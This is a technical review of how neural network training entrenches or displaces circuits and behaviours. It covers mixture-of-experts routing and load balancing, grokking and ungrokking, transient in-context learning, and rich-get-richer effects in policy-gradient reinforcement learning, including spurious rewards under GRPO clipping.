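The most common remedy is still a balancing penalty, according to *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026). The usual version multiplies each expert's share of the inputs by its average router weight and sums the results. As a side effect, the penalty sends a gradient to every expert's router weights on every input, including those of experts that did not process it. Ahrac and colleagues compared otherwise identical networks with and without the penalty and found that it made the experts' router weights nearly three times more similar to each other, which makes it harder for the router to tell the experts apart.

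*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced an alternative that doesn't add anything to the loss. Each expert gets a bias $b_i$, which the router adds to its score when choosing experts but ignores when weighting their outputs. After each batch,

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \gamma\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{N} - f_i\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the expert's share of the assignments, and $\gamma$ is now the size of the adjustment. In the two-expert example, the scores were 0.41 apart. With adjustments of 0.001, the gap closes after about 200 batches if the scores themselves don't change, and the second expert begins to learn. In *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, no experts died out under this method.

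*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a recent family of large models, combines such biases with a slight penalty against extreme imbalance within a single text. In the first few layers, a fixed rule assigns each word to its experts, so no learned preference can reinforce itself. In the experiments of *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), the worst setting was a weak penalty without biases, but adding biases made networks with many experts worse.

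Balancing also can't identify which expert would do best. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) points out that the usual penalties depend only on the router's scores and on how it distributed the inputs. They may get a neglected expert tried more often, but they don't measure whether it would have lowered the loss on a particular word.

Even with balancing, models still use some experts heavily across subjects. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) compared the experts that three language models used most in different subject areas. These sets overlapped by about 87%, even in OLMoE, whose developers had used a balancing penalty. The routing was also very concentrated, with Gini coefficients, a standard measure of inequality, of 0.90 to 0.95. This is weaker evidence than the overlap, because a router that picks 8 of 64 experts and weights them equally has a Gini coefficient of 0.875 on any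 single input. But the experts shared across subjects may simply do work that every subject needs, such as handling common words.

Experts that specialise rarely do so by subject. *RouterInterp* (2026) suggests that each expert handles a scattered collection of narrow topics, and *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing follows similarities in the network's internal activity, which need not match human categories. One would expect this if experts attract inputs that overlap with those they have already processed.

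### Pathways that race each other

A part of a network can also get more training because more tasks need it. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, studied this in gated deep linear networks, where switches turn pathways on or off for each input. The researchers set the switches in advance, so the network does not learn the routing.

The paper's main example resembles translation between ten languages. With $M$ kinds of input and $M$ kinds of output, there are $M^2$ routes from input to output. The network could learn a separate pathway for each route, or it could convert all inputs into one shared representation and produce every output from that.

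Let $B_c$ be the strength of one connection $c$ for a given pattern in the data. Saxe and colleagues showed that, from suitable starting weights,

$$\tau\frac{dB_c}{dt} = \sum_{p\,\ni\,c} B_{p\setminus c}\Big[S(p) - \sum_j B_j D(j,p)\Big]$$

The outer sum includes every path $p$ that runs through the connection. $B_{p\setminus c}$ is the product of the strengths of the path's other connections, as in ordinary deep linear networks. The bracket is the path's remaining error, which is the target $S(p)$ minus what all paths $j$ to the same output already contribute. The $D$ terms measure how strongly the inputs to two paths vary together. A connection on many paths has more terms in its sum, so it learns faster, other things being equal.

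Suppose that $P$ routes share the same hidden layer, that all routes appear equally often, and that $B_1$ is the strength of the first and last layers and $B_2$ that of the hidden layer. Then

$$\tau\frac{dB_1}{dt} = \frac{\sqrt{P}}{M^2}\,B_1B_2\,[S - B_2B_1^2D], \qquad \tau\frac{dB_2}{dt} = \frac{P}{M^2}\,B_1^2\,[S - B_2B_1^2D]$$

With ten languages, the hidden layer of a dedicated pathway ($P = 1$) learns from only one example in a hundred, while that of a fully shared pathway ($P = 100$) learns from all of them. If all strengths start at the same tiny value, the equations imply that the shared pathway starts growing rapidly about 24 times sooner. A dedicated pathway would have to start about 24 times stronger to keep up.

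The shared pathway then removes the error that the dedicated pathways would have learned from. This widens its lead and can keep them from learning, but it gets that lead by being useful on more inputs. A pathway that handles only one narrow route is therefore at a disadvantage, even if it was established first.

The theory predicts that networks will learn shared representations, so they should handle routes they never saw in training. In Saxe and colleagues' simulations, shared pathways won reliably once training covered about 40% of the routes. They found a similar threshold with images, using 100 rotations or other transformations of handwritten digits as inputs and 100 transformations of the labels as outputs. With large starting weights, networks still learned the routes they trained on but failed on new ones, which fits the earlier finding that extreme leads require small starting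 weights.

### Networks without a router

Most of the networks in the earlier sections are dense, meaning that every input passes through all of their weights. But a dense network's neurons can still switch off. For a ReLU neuron with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $v$, gradient descent on an example with error $e$ makes the change

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases}\eta\, e\, v\, x & \text{if } w\cdot x > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

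The outgoing weight doesn't change when the neuron is off either, because its gradient is proportional to the neuron's output. So each neuron learns only from the examples that activate it, much as an expert learns only from the inputs it receives.

Saxe and colleagues used this similarity to predict how a dense network learns XOR, where the answer is yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. They found that the trained network's neurons fell into four types, so they built a gated network with four paths, each active on one example. Its learning curve closely matched that of the dense network, which had 128 hidden neurons and started from small weights. But XOR has only four examples, and they had to work out the right switches themselves.

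Neurons have a feedback loop similar to the one between routers and experts. If a neuron helps on an input, the update above raises its weighted sum on that input and similar ones, so it may start to respond to inputs that previously left it off. It then learns from more examples than a rival that stayed off. If a neuron hurts, its activity falls, and it can end up inactive on all the training data. A neuron in that state gets no gradient, like an expert that the router never picks.

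But dense networks lack the strongest part of the expert loop, which is that the router excludes the experts it doesn't pick. Activating one neuron doesn't turn another off, so two circuits can respond to the same input and both learn from it as long as some error remains. Two ReLU neurons that are active on exactly the same inputs and equally useful would roughly keep their starting ratio, so a lead widens only if one of them becomes active more often. Many recent language models also use smoother activation functions, which still give a neuron a weak gradient when it is nearly off. Attention is closer to a router, since positions in the input compete for a fixed total of attention weight, but that competition is between sources of information rather than between circuits.

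The rule about inactive parts carries over to dense networks much better than the competition for inputs does. This is why the chatbot's habit of answering in French could survive training on messages that never mention Paris. But an inactive circuit can still stop working if training changes weights it shares with other circuits.

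## How an established circuit gets displaced

A circuit that stays in use is more exposed to change than an inactive one. In several well-studied cases, further training on the same data replaced a circuit that already got every training example right.

### Grokking as a change of circuit

The best-known case is grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to generalising that Merrill and colleagues saw in their parity network. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in networks trained on small arithmetic tasks. The puzzle is why a network changes when it already answers every training example correctly.

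Varma and colleagues studied grokking mainly in small transformers trained on addition modulo 113. In one randomly chosen run, the network had memorised every training sum by step 200. Over the next 1,300 steps, the memorising and generalising circuits both produced larger logits, while the total size of the weights fell. The generalising circuit then overtook the memorising one. The loss on new sums began to fall at step 3,500, and by step 6,000 the network generalised well. The circuit measurements are approximate because the researchers attributed the part of the logits that fitted the trigonometric formula for modular addition to the generalising circuit and counted the rest as memorisation, which tends to overstate the generalising circuit.

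One explanation is that weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, the one that produces larger logits for the same total size of its weights. Larger logits still lower the loss a little even when every answer is already right, so training can keep moving weight towards that circuit.

A more efficient circuit produces grokking only if it is also slower to learn. In a simulation, Varma and colleagues made the memorising circuit half as efficient in its use of weights as the generalising one, but much faster to learn. The memorising circuit dominated at first. The generalising circuit began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, and then replaced the memorising one. When both circuits learned equally fast, the delay disappeared. When the generalising circuit was the less efficient one, the loss on new examples stayed high.

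Efficiency also depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store something extra for almost every new example, so as the dataset grows it needs larger weights to produce the same logits. A general rule already covers the new examples. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size above which generalising is more efficient than memorising.

Researchers tested this by training networks that each relied on one kind of circuit. They trained one group on random labels, which leave no pattern to generalise, so those networks had to memorise. For the generalising group, they trained networks on large datasets and kept those whose logits came almost entirely from the trigonometric formula. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce logits of the same size, while the generalising networks did not. But efficiency varied a lot with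 the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorising circuits were more efficient than some of the generalising ones.

### Losing the general rule again

The theory also predicts that shrinking the dataset enough should displace an established general rule. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums until the networks generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell sharply, to nearly zero. The researchers call this ungrokking and found it on many of the nine other arithmetic and symmetry tasks they tried.

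Ungrokking is strong evidence that a circuit can be displaced even while it works. The general rule still gave the right answer for every example left in the training set, but memorising those few examples took smaller weights.

The strength of weight decay hardly affected the final accuracy. This was another prediction, because the critical size depends only on which circuit is more efficient.

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. The theory left open whether both would then contribute to the network's output or only one would. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 sums. At least six clearly ended with middling accuracy on new sums, and in one example it was 83%.

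### An illustration of displacement

The following illustrative calculation shows how a late circuit can catch up. An incumbent of strength $a$ produces an output of $c_{\text{old}}\,a^2$, and a newcomer of strength $b$ produces $c_{\text{new}}\,b^2$. A larger $c$ means more output from the same weight, so $c$ plays the part of efficiency. The outputs add up, both circuits share the error $E$, and weight decay shrinks each strength at rate $L$:

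$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2c_{\text{old}}\,aE - La, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 2c_{\text{new}}\,bE - Lb$$

Once the incumbent has settled, its growth and decay cancel, which fixes the error at $E = L/(2c_{\text{old}})$. Weight decay therefore prevents the incumbent from removing the error completely. While the newcomer is small, its percentage growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{b}\frac{db}{dt} = L\left(\frac{c_{\text{new}}}{c_{\text{old}}} - 1\right)$$

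With $L = 0.01$ and 1.5 times the incumbent's efficiency, the newcomer grows by 0.5% per unit of time. If it starts at a thousandth of the incumbent's strength, it takes roughly 1,400 units to match the incumbent, which then decays towards zero. If it starts ten times smaller, it needs only about 460 more units. Making the decay ten times weaker makes the displacement take ten times as long but doesn't change which circuit wins, much as the strength of weight decay hardly affected the outcome of ungrokking.

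Without decay, the newcomer never catches up, because both circuits stop changing once the incumbent has removed the error. Under the classification loss, a little error always remains, so the newcomer keeps growing. But its strength grows only as the incumbent's strength to the power of 1.5, so the incumbent would have to become a million times stronger before the newcomer caught up.

The result also depends on how many weights each circuit multiplies. Let $r$ be the newcomer's strength divided by the incumbent's. If the newcomer is again 1.5 times as efficient and the incumbent has settled, the same calculation gives:

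| Output of each circuit | Newcomer's percentage growth rate | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| $ca$ | $L(1.5/r - 1)$ | The newcomer grows from any size, and both circuits survive |
| $ca^2$ | $L(1.5 - 1)$ | The newcomer grows from any size above zero and takes over |
| $ca^3$ | $L(1.5\,r - 1)$ | The newcomer shrinks unless $r$ is above two thirds |

A cubed newcomer with a thousandth of the incumbent's strength loses almost 1% of its strength per unit of time, even though it is the better circuit. To grow, it would already need to produce 44% as much output as the incumbent.

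Varma and colleagues proved a related theorem about circuits that give identical training answers under ordinary weight decay. Suppose that multiplying all of a circuit's weights by $s$ multiplies its output by $s^\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, the loss is lowest when all the weight is on the most efficient circuit. They describe the case above 2 as a "rich get richer" effect. If $\kappa$ is below 2, the loss is lowest when every circuit keeps some weight. Their simulation used $\kappa = 1.2$, for which the best solution makes the generalising circuit eight times as strong as the memorising one.

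However, the theorem identifies the best solution, which gradient descent does not always reach. In the cubed case, the best solution uses only the efficient newcomer, but gradient descent stays with the incumbent. So multiplication can make a lead permanent even when weight decay favours the other circuit.

A small circuit can get stuck even without an established circuit to compete with. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, found that weight decay can create bad minima at zero in networks with more than one hidden layer, but that networks with a single hidden layer behave differently. Those networks have two sets of weights in a row, which corresponds to the squared case.

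New data can lower the barrier for a cubed newcomer. Suppose the incumbent has an efficiency and strength of about 1, the target is 1, and the data change so that the incumbent no longer helps. The error returns to about 1, and the newcomer needs a strength of only about 0.002 to grow faster than it decays. At a strength of 0.001, it would still disappear.

In the illustration, the incumbent therefore keeps its lead permanently if it leaves no error, or if the rival depends on several weights at once and is still too small. Otherwise, even a slightly more efficient rival eventually displaces it.

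### Displacement without weight decay

Real networks can grok without weight decay, which the illustration does not explain. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their account. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker bias toward efficient circuits, since grokking without weight decay is usually slower and harder to produce.

Other evidence challenges the focus on weight size. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) notes that Kumar and colleagues observed grokking on clock addition without weight decay. The total size of the weights rose during grokking, but it should have fallen if training were simply moving towards solutions with smaller weights. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that delayed generalisation can occur without weight decay in a simplified model, where regularisation determines whether the network can reach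 a given accuracy on new examples.

Weight decay still often determines how quickly a new circuit displaces an established one. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that stronger decay generally led to faster grokking. The trend was clear with the optimisers AdamW and Muon but not with Adam, which treats decay as part of the gradient and rescales the two together.

Weight decay may also affect whether the general rule lasts. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network trained without decay grokked and later lost its accuracy on new examples. With a small amount of decay, the accuracy stayed at its peak. But in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), removing decay after a network had grokked a task with nested brackets lowered its accuracy by only 0.009. The two results are compatible if the general rule, once learned, works without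 decay, but something else can then slowly grow and spoil the answers.

Sager and colleagues also found that the work became concentrated in fewer neurons during the delay before grokking, and that the concentration barely changed afterwards. Much of the competition inside a network can therefore still be going on after its training accuracy has levelled off.

### A general strategy that fades

A more specific strategy can also displace a general one. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave 12-layer transformers eight labeled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, drawn differently, and every character kept its label throughout training. A network could therefore copy the label from its input (in-context learning) or recall it from its weights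 (in-weights learning).

To find out which strategy a network was using, the researchers randomly relabelled the input characters as 0 or 1, so that only copying could give the right answer. Accuracy on this test rose, then slowly declined while the training loss kept falling. The researchers trained networks for up to 50 million steps, whereas earlier experiments on the same kind of data had stopped after 500,000, before accuracy peaked.

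Copying was enough to solve the training task, so its decline needs an explanation. As a hypothesis for later work, the researchers suggested that attention never matches two drawings perfectly and always leaves a little weight on the wrong characters. Some loss would therefore remain, which in-weights learning could reduce.

The two strategies also seem to compete for capacity inside the network. Wider networks, which can carry more information between layers, reached a higher peak of in-context learning and lost it more slowly. When only one strategy could solve the task, extra width consistently helped in-weights learning but not copying, so the benefit to copying in the mixed task probably came from reduced competition for capacity. Making the networks deeper had no consistent effect.

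A moderate penalty on squared weights, which acts much like weight decay, kept in-context learning from fading for as long as the experiments ran, and in-weights learning faded instead. With a very strong penalty, in-context learning faded again. These results suggest that copying from context needs smaller weights, which fits the circuit-efficiency explanation proposed by Varma and colleagues. Weight decay on the attention layers alone didn't prevent the fading, but weight decay on the layers thought to store memorised facts helped.

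Whether an established circuit survives can depend on whether training penalizes large weights. Without a penalty, the strategy with the lower training loss gradually takes over, but a penalty can keep the strategy that needs less weight ahead.

### Rivals that build each other's parts

In a later experiment by Singh and colleagues (2025), the network switched from copying to a hybrid of copying and memory. The experiment also explains why copying appears in the first place. If the two strategies only competed, copying should be easier to learn without the hybrid. The researchers tested this by changing which label went with which character from one input to the next, so that only copying worked. Networks instead got stuck on a long plateau.

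A new network learned to copy quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had settled on the hybrid strategy and kept that layer fixed. Because the donor network had once used copying itself, they repeated the test with a donor that had trained only on data where copying could not work. Its second layer still helped if they took it after about 10 to 32 million training sequences. Earlier than that, the useful parts had not formed, and later the layer had probably become too specialised.

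The cooperation also has a limit. In one experiment, a network trained only on the hybrid strategy before switching to the ordinary data, where new networks learn to copy. After an early switch, copying appeared for a while and then faded. After a late switch, it never appeared. This is good evidence that the hybrid can block copying, but it may have done so either by leaving little error or by changing the shared layer so much that copying could no longer use it.

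A small mathematical model captures both the help and the rivalry. Each strategy is a product of three vectors, of which it shares two with the other. Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ measure how far copying and the hybrid are from complete, and let $a$ and $d$ be the vectors that only copying and only the hybrid use. The loss is

$$(\ell_1 + \mu)\,\ell_2 + \alpha\,|a|^2|d|^2$$

The last term penalises the network for having both strategies at once. The constant $\mu$ represents the disadvantage that copying has even when fully formed. Because $\ell_2$ is multiplied by $\ell_1 + \mu$, the push towards the hybrid shrinks as copying improves, but it never falls to zero while $\mu$ is positive. In simulations with $\mu = 0.1$, copying formed first because its vector was shorter and quicker to learn. The hybrid then slowly replaced it, which did not happen with $\mu = 0$.

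Based on the model, Singh and colleagues tried to make copying last by putting exactly the same drawing in the input as the one to be labelled. This made matching easier, so the slower strategy was no longer better than copying, the faster one. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network. In a 12-layer network, it showed no sign of fading, although even without the change it had not fully faded by the end of the run.

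### How varied data change the winner

Data can also favour one strategy by making the other harder to learn. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence followed one of $N$ tables giving the probability that one symbol comes after another. A network can identify which training table produced a sequence and recall it, or it can estimate the table from the sequence alone. The first method predicts better on the training tables, but the second also works on new ones. Either method can use the frequencies of single symbols or of pairs, so there are four possible algorithms.

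The networks relied on recall when there were few tables and on estimation when there were many. With an intermediate number, estimation from pairs took over abruptly, then slowly gave way to recall after about 1,000 steps because recall fitted the training tables better. The sequences were new at every step, so a general strategy can fade even when no sequence repeats, as long as the same tables keep returning.

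Park and colleagues found that a weighted average of the four algorithms matched the networks' predictions almost exactly. The weights they fitted on familiar tables also predicted how well the networks would do on new ones. But a network could behave like a mixture of four algorithms without containing four circuits.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the circuits by replacing the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. They found a different circuit for each algorithm. Networks restricted to slightly modified versions of these circuits kept much of their performance.

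They also identified two thresholds in the number of tables. Below the first, the memorising circuit forms before the general pair-based one can, and the network never generalises fully. This is a race, and the faster circuit wins. Between the two thresholds, the general circuit forms first and later gives way. The time it lasts grows roughly as

$$(K_2^* - K)^{-2}$$

where $K$ is the number of tables and $K_2^*$ the second threshold. Halving the distance to the threshold makes the general circuit last about four times as long. Above the threshold, Gibson and colleagues hypothesise that it stays indefinitely, because the network can't reliably store and retrieve that many tables. They inferred this from the trend and from the limits of the memorising circuit, since no experiment can run forever.

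Width had a different effect here than in the experiments with handwritten characters. When Park and colleagues made their network four times as wide, it needed 16 times as many tables before estimation from pairs appeared. They concluded that the larger network learned to recall the tables relatively faster. Extra width can therefore reduce competition for capacity between strategies, but it can also help memorisation, and which effect is stronger seems to depend on the task.

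A recent theory questions whether displacement requires competing circuits. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) studied kernel machines, which combine fixed features instead of learning new ones. The machines had to infer a linear rule from a few examples, and their training data was based on a limited set of rules. As the amount of training data grew, they first learned simple parts of the memorising solution, which by themselves were nearly the same as the general solution. Learning the more complex parts then pulled their answers towards the training rules, and they performed worse on new rules.

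In this account, the general solution is an unfinished version of the memorising one. As their theory predicted, the researchers delayed memorisation in transformers by removing the more complex statistics of the training rules while keeping the number of rules the same. So a strategy's rise and fall in a network's behaviour doesn't by itself show that one circuit displaced another. But the kernel result doesn't rule out separate circuits in Gibson and colleagues' networks, where tracing found them. In both accounts, the general solution gives way because it leaves some training error.

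### What a late circuit needs

A better circuit can displace an established one late in training only while something still changes the weights in the better circuit's favour. In the character-labelling networks, this was probably the small error that copying left. In the illustration, it was weight decay, which kept the error from vanishing. Without either the error or weight decay, the established circuit would remain, however inefficient it was.

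The late circuit also has to be large enough to use that push, and Varma and colleagues' experiments suggest that starting weights matter. Networks that began with the general circuit still got about 70% of new sums right after further training on only 800 to 1,000 examples, while one that began from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to do as well. On the smaller datasets, networks that began with the general circuit also reached a lower training loss than those that began from random weights. A better solution that included the general circuit therefore existed, but the networks without that circuit had not reached it. The memorising circuit's dominance in those networks looks lasting, although longer training might still have ended it.

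Displacement also requires enough further training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) lists a sufficiently long time at low loss among its sufficient conditions for grokking. Power and colleagues found that the time to grok grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, and some of Varma and colleagues' networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalised. Developers usually stop training long before that, so a circuit that would eventually be displaced can still determine how the finished model behaves.

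## Reinforcement learning, where common behaviours are updated most

In reinforcement learning, the model's own behaviour produces the training examples, whereas researchers chose them in the experiments on displacement. The model answers or acts and receives a reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. A model's policy is the probabilities with which it chooses what to do, and data from its current policy are called on-policy data. A behaviour that is already common appears more often in these data, so training has more chances to reinforce it.

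### Two correct answers, one of them rare

Suppose a model chooses among several answers to one question. Answer $i$ has a score $s_i$ and earns a reward $r_i$. The scores determine the probabilities and the average reward $\bar r$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$$

Policy gradient methods change the scores in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. A small increase in $s_i$ raises $p_i$ at a rate of $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other $p_j$ at a rate of $p_i p_j$. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

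$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial s_i} = p_i(1-p_i)\,r_i - \sum_{j \neq i} p_i p_j r_j = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

An answer's score therefore changes in proportion to how often the model gives it, multiplied by how far its reward is above or below average. In practice, training estimates this gradient from sampled answers, and answer $i$ makes up a fraction $p_i$ of the samples.

Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and a wrong answer a probability of 0.3. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.7. The answers' scores change by 0.18, 0.03 and −0.21. The common correct answer's score rises six times as much as the rare one's, although both answers earn the same reward.

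The rare answer's probability falls at first, from 0.100 to 0.097 after one step of size 1. It can rise only if the answer's score rises faster than the average score, which here goes up by 0.048.

This is the same growth law as for the cubed circuits, because the percentage growth of $e^{s_i}$ is proportional to $p_i$. For two equally rewarded answers, the difference between their values of $e^{-s}$ stays constant, so the ratio of their probabilities keeps growing. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proved that this happens among any number of equally good policies, as long as some worse ones also exist.

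They left open whether the most common of the best policies eventually takes over completely, but their equations imply that it does. The score changes add up to zero, and the scores of the worse policies fall without limit, so the leader's score must rise without limit. The scores of equally good rivals can't do the same, because the difference in $e^{-s}$ between them and the leader stays constant. The takeover is slow, because the gradient shrinks as the wrong answers disappear. In the example, the ratio eventually grows only with the square root of training time.

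Being common helps a behaviour only if it earns at least the average reward. If it earns less, the same factor $p_i$ makes its score fall faster.

### An update that keeps the ratio fixed

Ordinary gradient descent measures the size of a step by how much the scores change. The natural policy gradient measures it by how much the probabilities change, which cancels the factor $p_i$. Each score then changes by $r_i - \bar r$, and the probabilities follow the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

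$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

In the example, the probabilities now change at initial rates of 0.18, 0.03 and −0.21, which were previously the rates for the scores. The probabilities of both correct answers grow by the same 30%, so their ratio stays at 6 to 1.

| Answer | Starting probability | Score change, ordinary gradient | Score change, natural gradient | Probability once the wrong answer is down to 1%, ordinary | The same, natural |
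|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and correct | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Rare and correct | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | −0.21 | −0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

So learning from one's own behaviour doesn't by itself widen a lead. The widening also depends on how the algorithm measures a step.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) applies this kind of update to neural networks. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) describe a drawback in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, which is that the updates vary more from one batch to the next. An answer with a probability of 0.1 appears in only a tenth of the samples, so each of its updates has to be ten times as large to compensate.

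Many researchers train language models with GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The division makes updates larger on questions the model rarely gets right. But it scales the updates for all the answers to a question by the same number, so the common correct answer in the example would still gain six times as much as the rare one.

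### Policies planted in a language model

Barzdukas and colleagues tested these ideas on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. They labelled multiple-choice questions with a year from 2024 to 2027 and taught the model to imitate three policies. Each policy answered questions up to its cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Every answer also named the policy being followed, so the researchers could see which one was active. The policies supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples.

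The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled 2025. The policies with cutoffs of 2025 and 2026 were equally good at these, but the 2025 policy started out more common and ended up with 81% of the answers. It would have had 75% if the two had kept their 3 to 1 ratio and completely displaced the 2024 policy. Under the idealised equations for the ordinary gradient, its share would reach about 97% by the time the 2024 policy was down to 1%.

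This is at most weak evidence of a widening lead. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the shares come from the model's probabilities or from its single most likely answers, and using the most likely answers would exaggerate any lead. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment with the head start reversed.

The lead did not last. When training moved on to questions labelled 2026, which only the 2026 policy answered, that policy rose to 96%.

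### Learning one skill at a time

The factor $p_i$ can also make different skills compete. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied an agent that faces one of two situations, each with its own right action. Some of the agent's weights are specific to one situation, but one weight favours the same action in both, so learning the right action in one situation partly undoes learning in the other. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations, and let $g_k = J_k(1-J_k)$. Then

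$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2g_1^2 - g_1g_2, \qquad \frac{dJ_2}{dt} = 2g_2^2 - g_1g_2$$

If the agent is right 50% of the time in one situation and 10% in the other, the stronger skill improves at a rate of 0.10 while the weaker one gets worse at 0.006. The weaker skill rarely produces a rewarded action, so there is too little data to counteract the interference.

In supervised learning, the trainers supply the right action every time, however unlikely the agent is to choose it. With the same weights and starting point, the weaker skill would improve at a rate of 0.117 and the stronger one at 0.025. Interference therefore holds the weaker skill back only if the skill's training data also depends on the agent's own behaviour.

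Schaul and colleagues found that, from more than half of typical low-performance starting points, one skill improves while the other stalls or declines. The second skill begins to improve only once the agent has nearly mastered the first. In a fifth of their runs, overall progress fell below 0.00001 per unit of time at its slowest point. With eight situations, the agent tended to learn the skills one after another, and each plateau seemed to last exponentially longer than the one before.

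The competition delays the weaker skill but doesn't block it permanently, because the gradient for the leading skill disappears once the agent has mastered it. But with a delay that grows exponentially, training may end before the agent learns the weaker skill.

In these experiments, both situations came up equally often. Schaul and colleagues expect a stronger "rich-get-richer effect" in larger environments, where an agent tends to return to places where it already earns rewards. If the agent's learned values determined which experience it collected, that would add to the effect. They also note that plateaus are not universal in deep reinforcement learning, possibly because common training methods already reduce the problem.

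### Converging on one format

Language models start reinforcement learning with habits from pretraining, their initial training on large amounts of text. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied which of these habits survive. The pretraining data of most models are secret, so they pretrained their own models from scratch, with 150 million or 1 billion weights. The data included three collections of worked maths problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 give solutions as code, each in its own recognisable format, and OpenMathInstruct2 gives them in ordinary language.

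The researchers then trained the models on grade-school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The models quickly converged on a single format. In a small model pretrained on all three collections, TinyGSM's format displaced the other two during the first pass through the problems, which was also when accuracy rose most.

The winning format was usually the most accurate one, even when it started out less common. One small model initially used OpenMathInstruct1's format for 62% of its answers and TinyGSM's for 28%, but it converged on TinyGSM's. This fits the policy gradient formula, which allows a better behaviour to overtake a more common one. The larger models tended to converge on ordinary language, probably because they were better at solving problems that way.

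But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data, its format became dominant instead, even though the model had started with a similar mix of formats and TinyGSM's was still more accurate. Accuracy ended up lower than in the other run and fell further near the end of training. The researchers call this a failure mode.

Barzdukas and colleagues' theorem cannot explain this failure, because it assumes that each policy's average reward stays fixed. In a real model, accuracy in a format can improve with training, and the most common format gets the most training. That format could therefore overtake one that was better at first, much as a router sends more inputs to an expert that learns faster. The results don't show whether this happened.

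Most of these contests were between formats with different accuracies, so they provide little evidence about equally useful rivals. A better example is a model pretrained only on TinyGSM, which initially used both single and double quotation marks around the comments in its code, then settled on one kind. The choice of quotation mark can hardly affect whether an answer is right. But random sampling can also make a model drift towards one of two equivalent behaviours, so the convergence doesn't prove that the initially more common one had an advantage.

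### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with rewards that had nothing to do with the quality of its answers. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of a standard set of 500 problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, compared with 21.4 points for rewarding answers at random and 24.1 points for rewarding only answers that matched a chosen wrong one.

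Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before this training, it already did so in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict its output. Its answers were far more accurate when they contained code. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code gradually rose to 95.6%.

After 150 steps of training with random rewards, the model solved 78 more problems than before. Of these, 64 came from the 142 problems on which it had switched from ordinary language to code. On the 268 problems where it used code both before and after training, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.2% to 57.8%. So training made the model use code more often without making it better at using code.

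The policy gradient formula doesn't predict this effect. If rewards are random, every answer has the same expected reward, so $r_i - \bar r$ averages zero and no behaviour should become more common. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how much one round of training can change the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word).

A typical limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to about 0.012 or fall to about 0.008 before its gradient is cut off. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore removes some of the downward pushes on common tokens but none of the upward ones, so random pushes no longer cancel out and these tokens become more common.

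When the researchers disabled clipping in three different ways, the steady rise in code disappeared, and accuracy went up or down by chance. This is good evidence for a rich-get-richer effect that comes from a detail of the algorithm, not from reward. The paper's first version left the exact mechanism to future work, but the February 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues presents clipping as the explanation.

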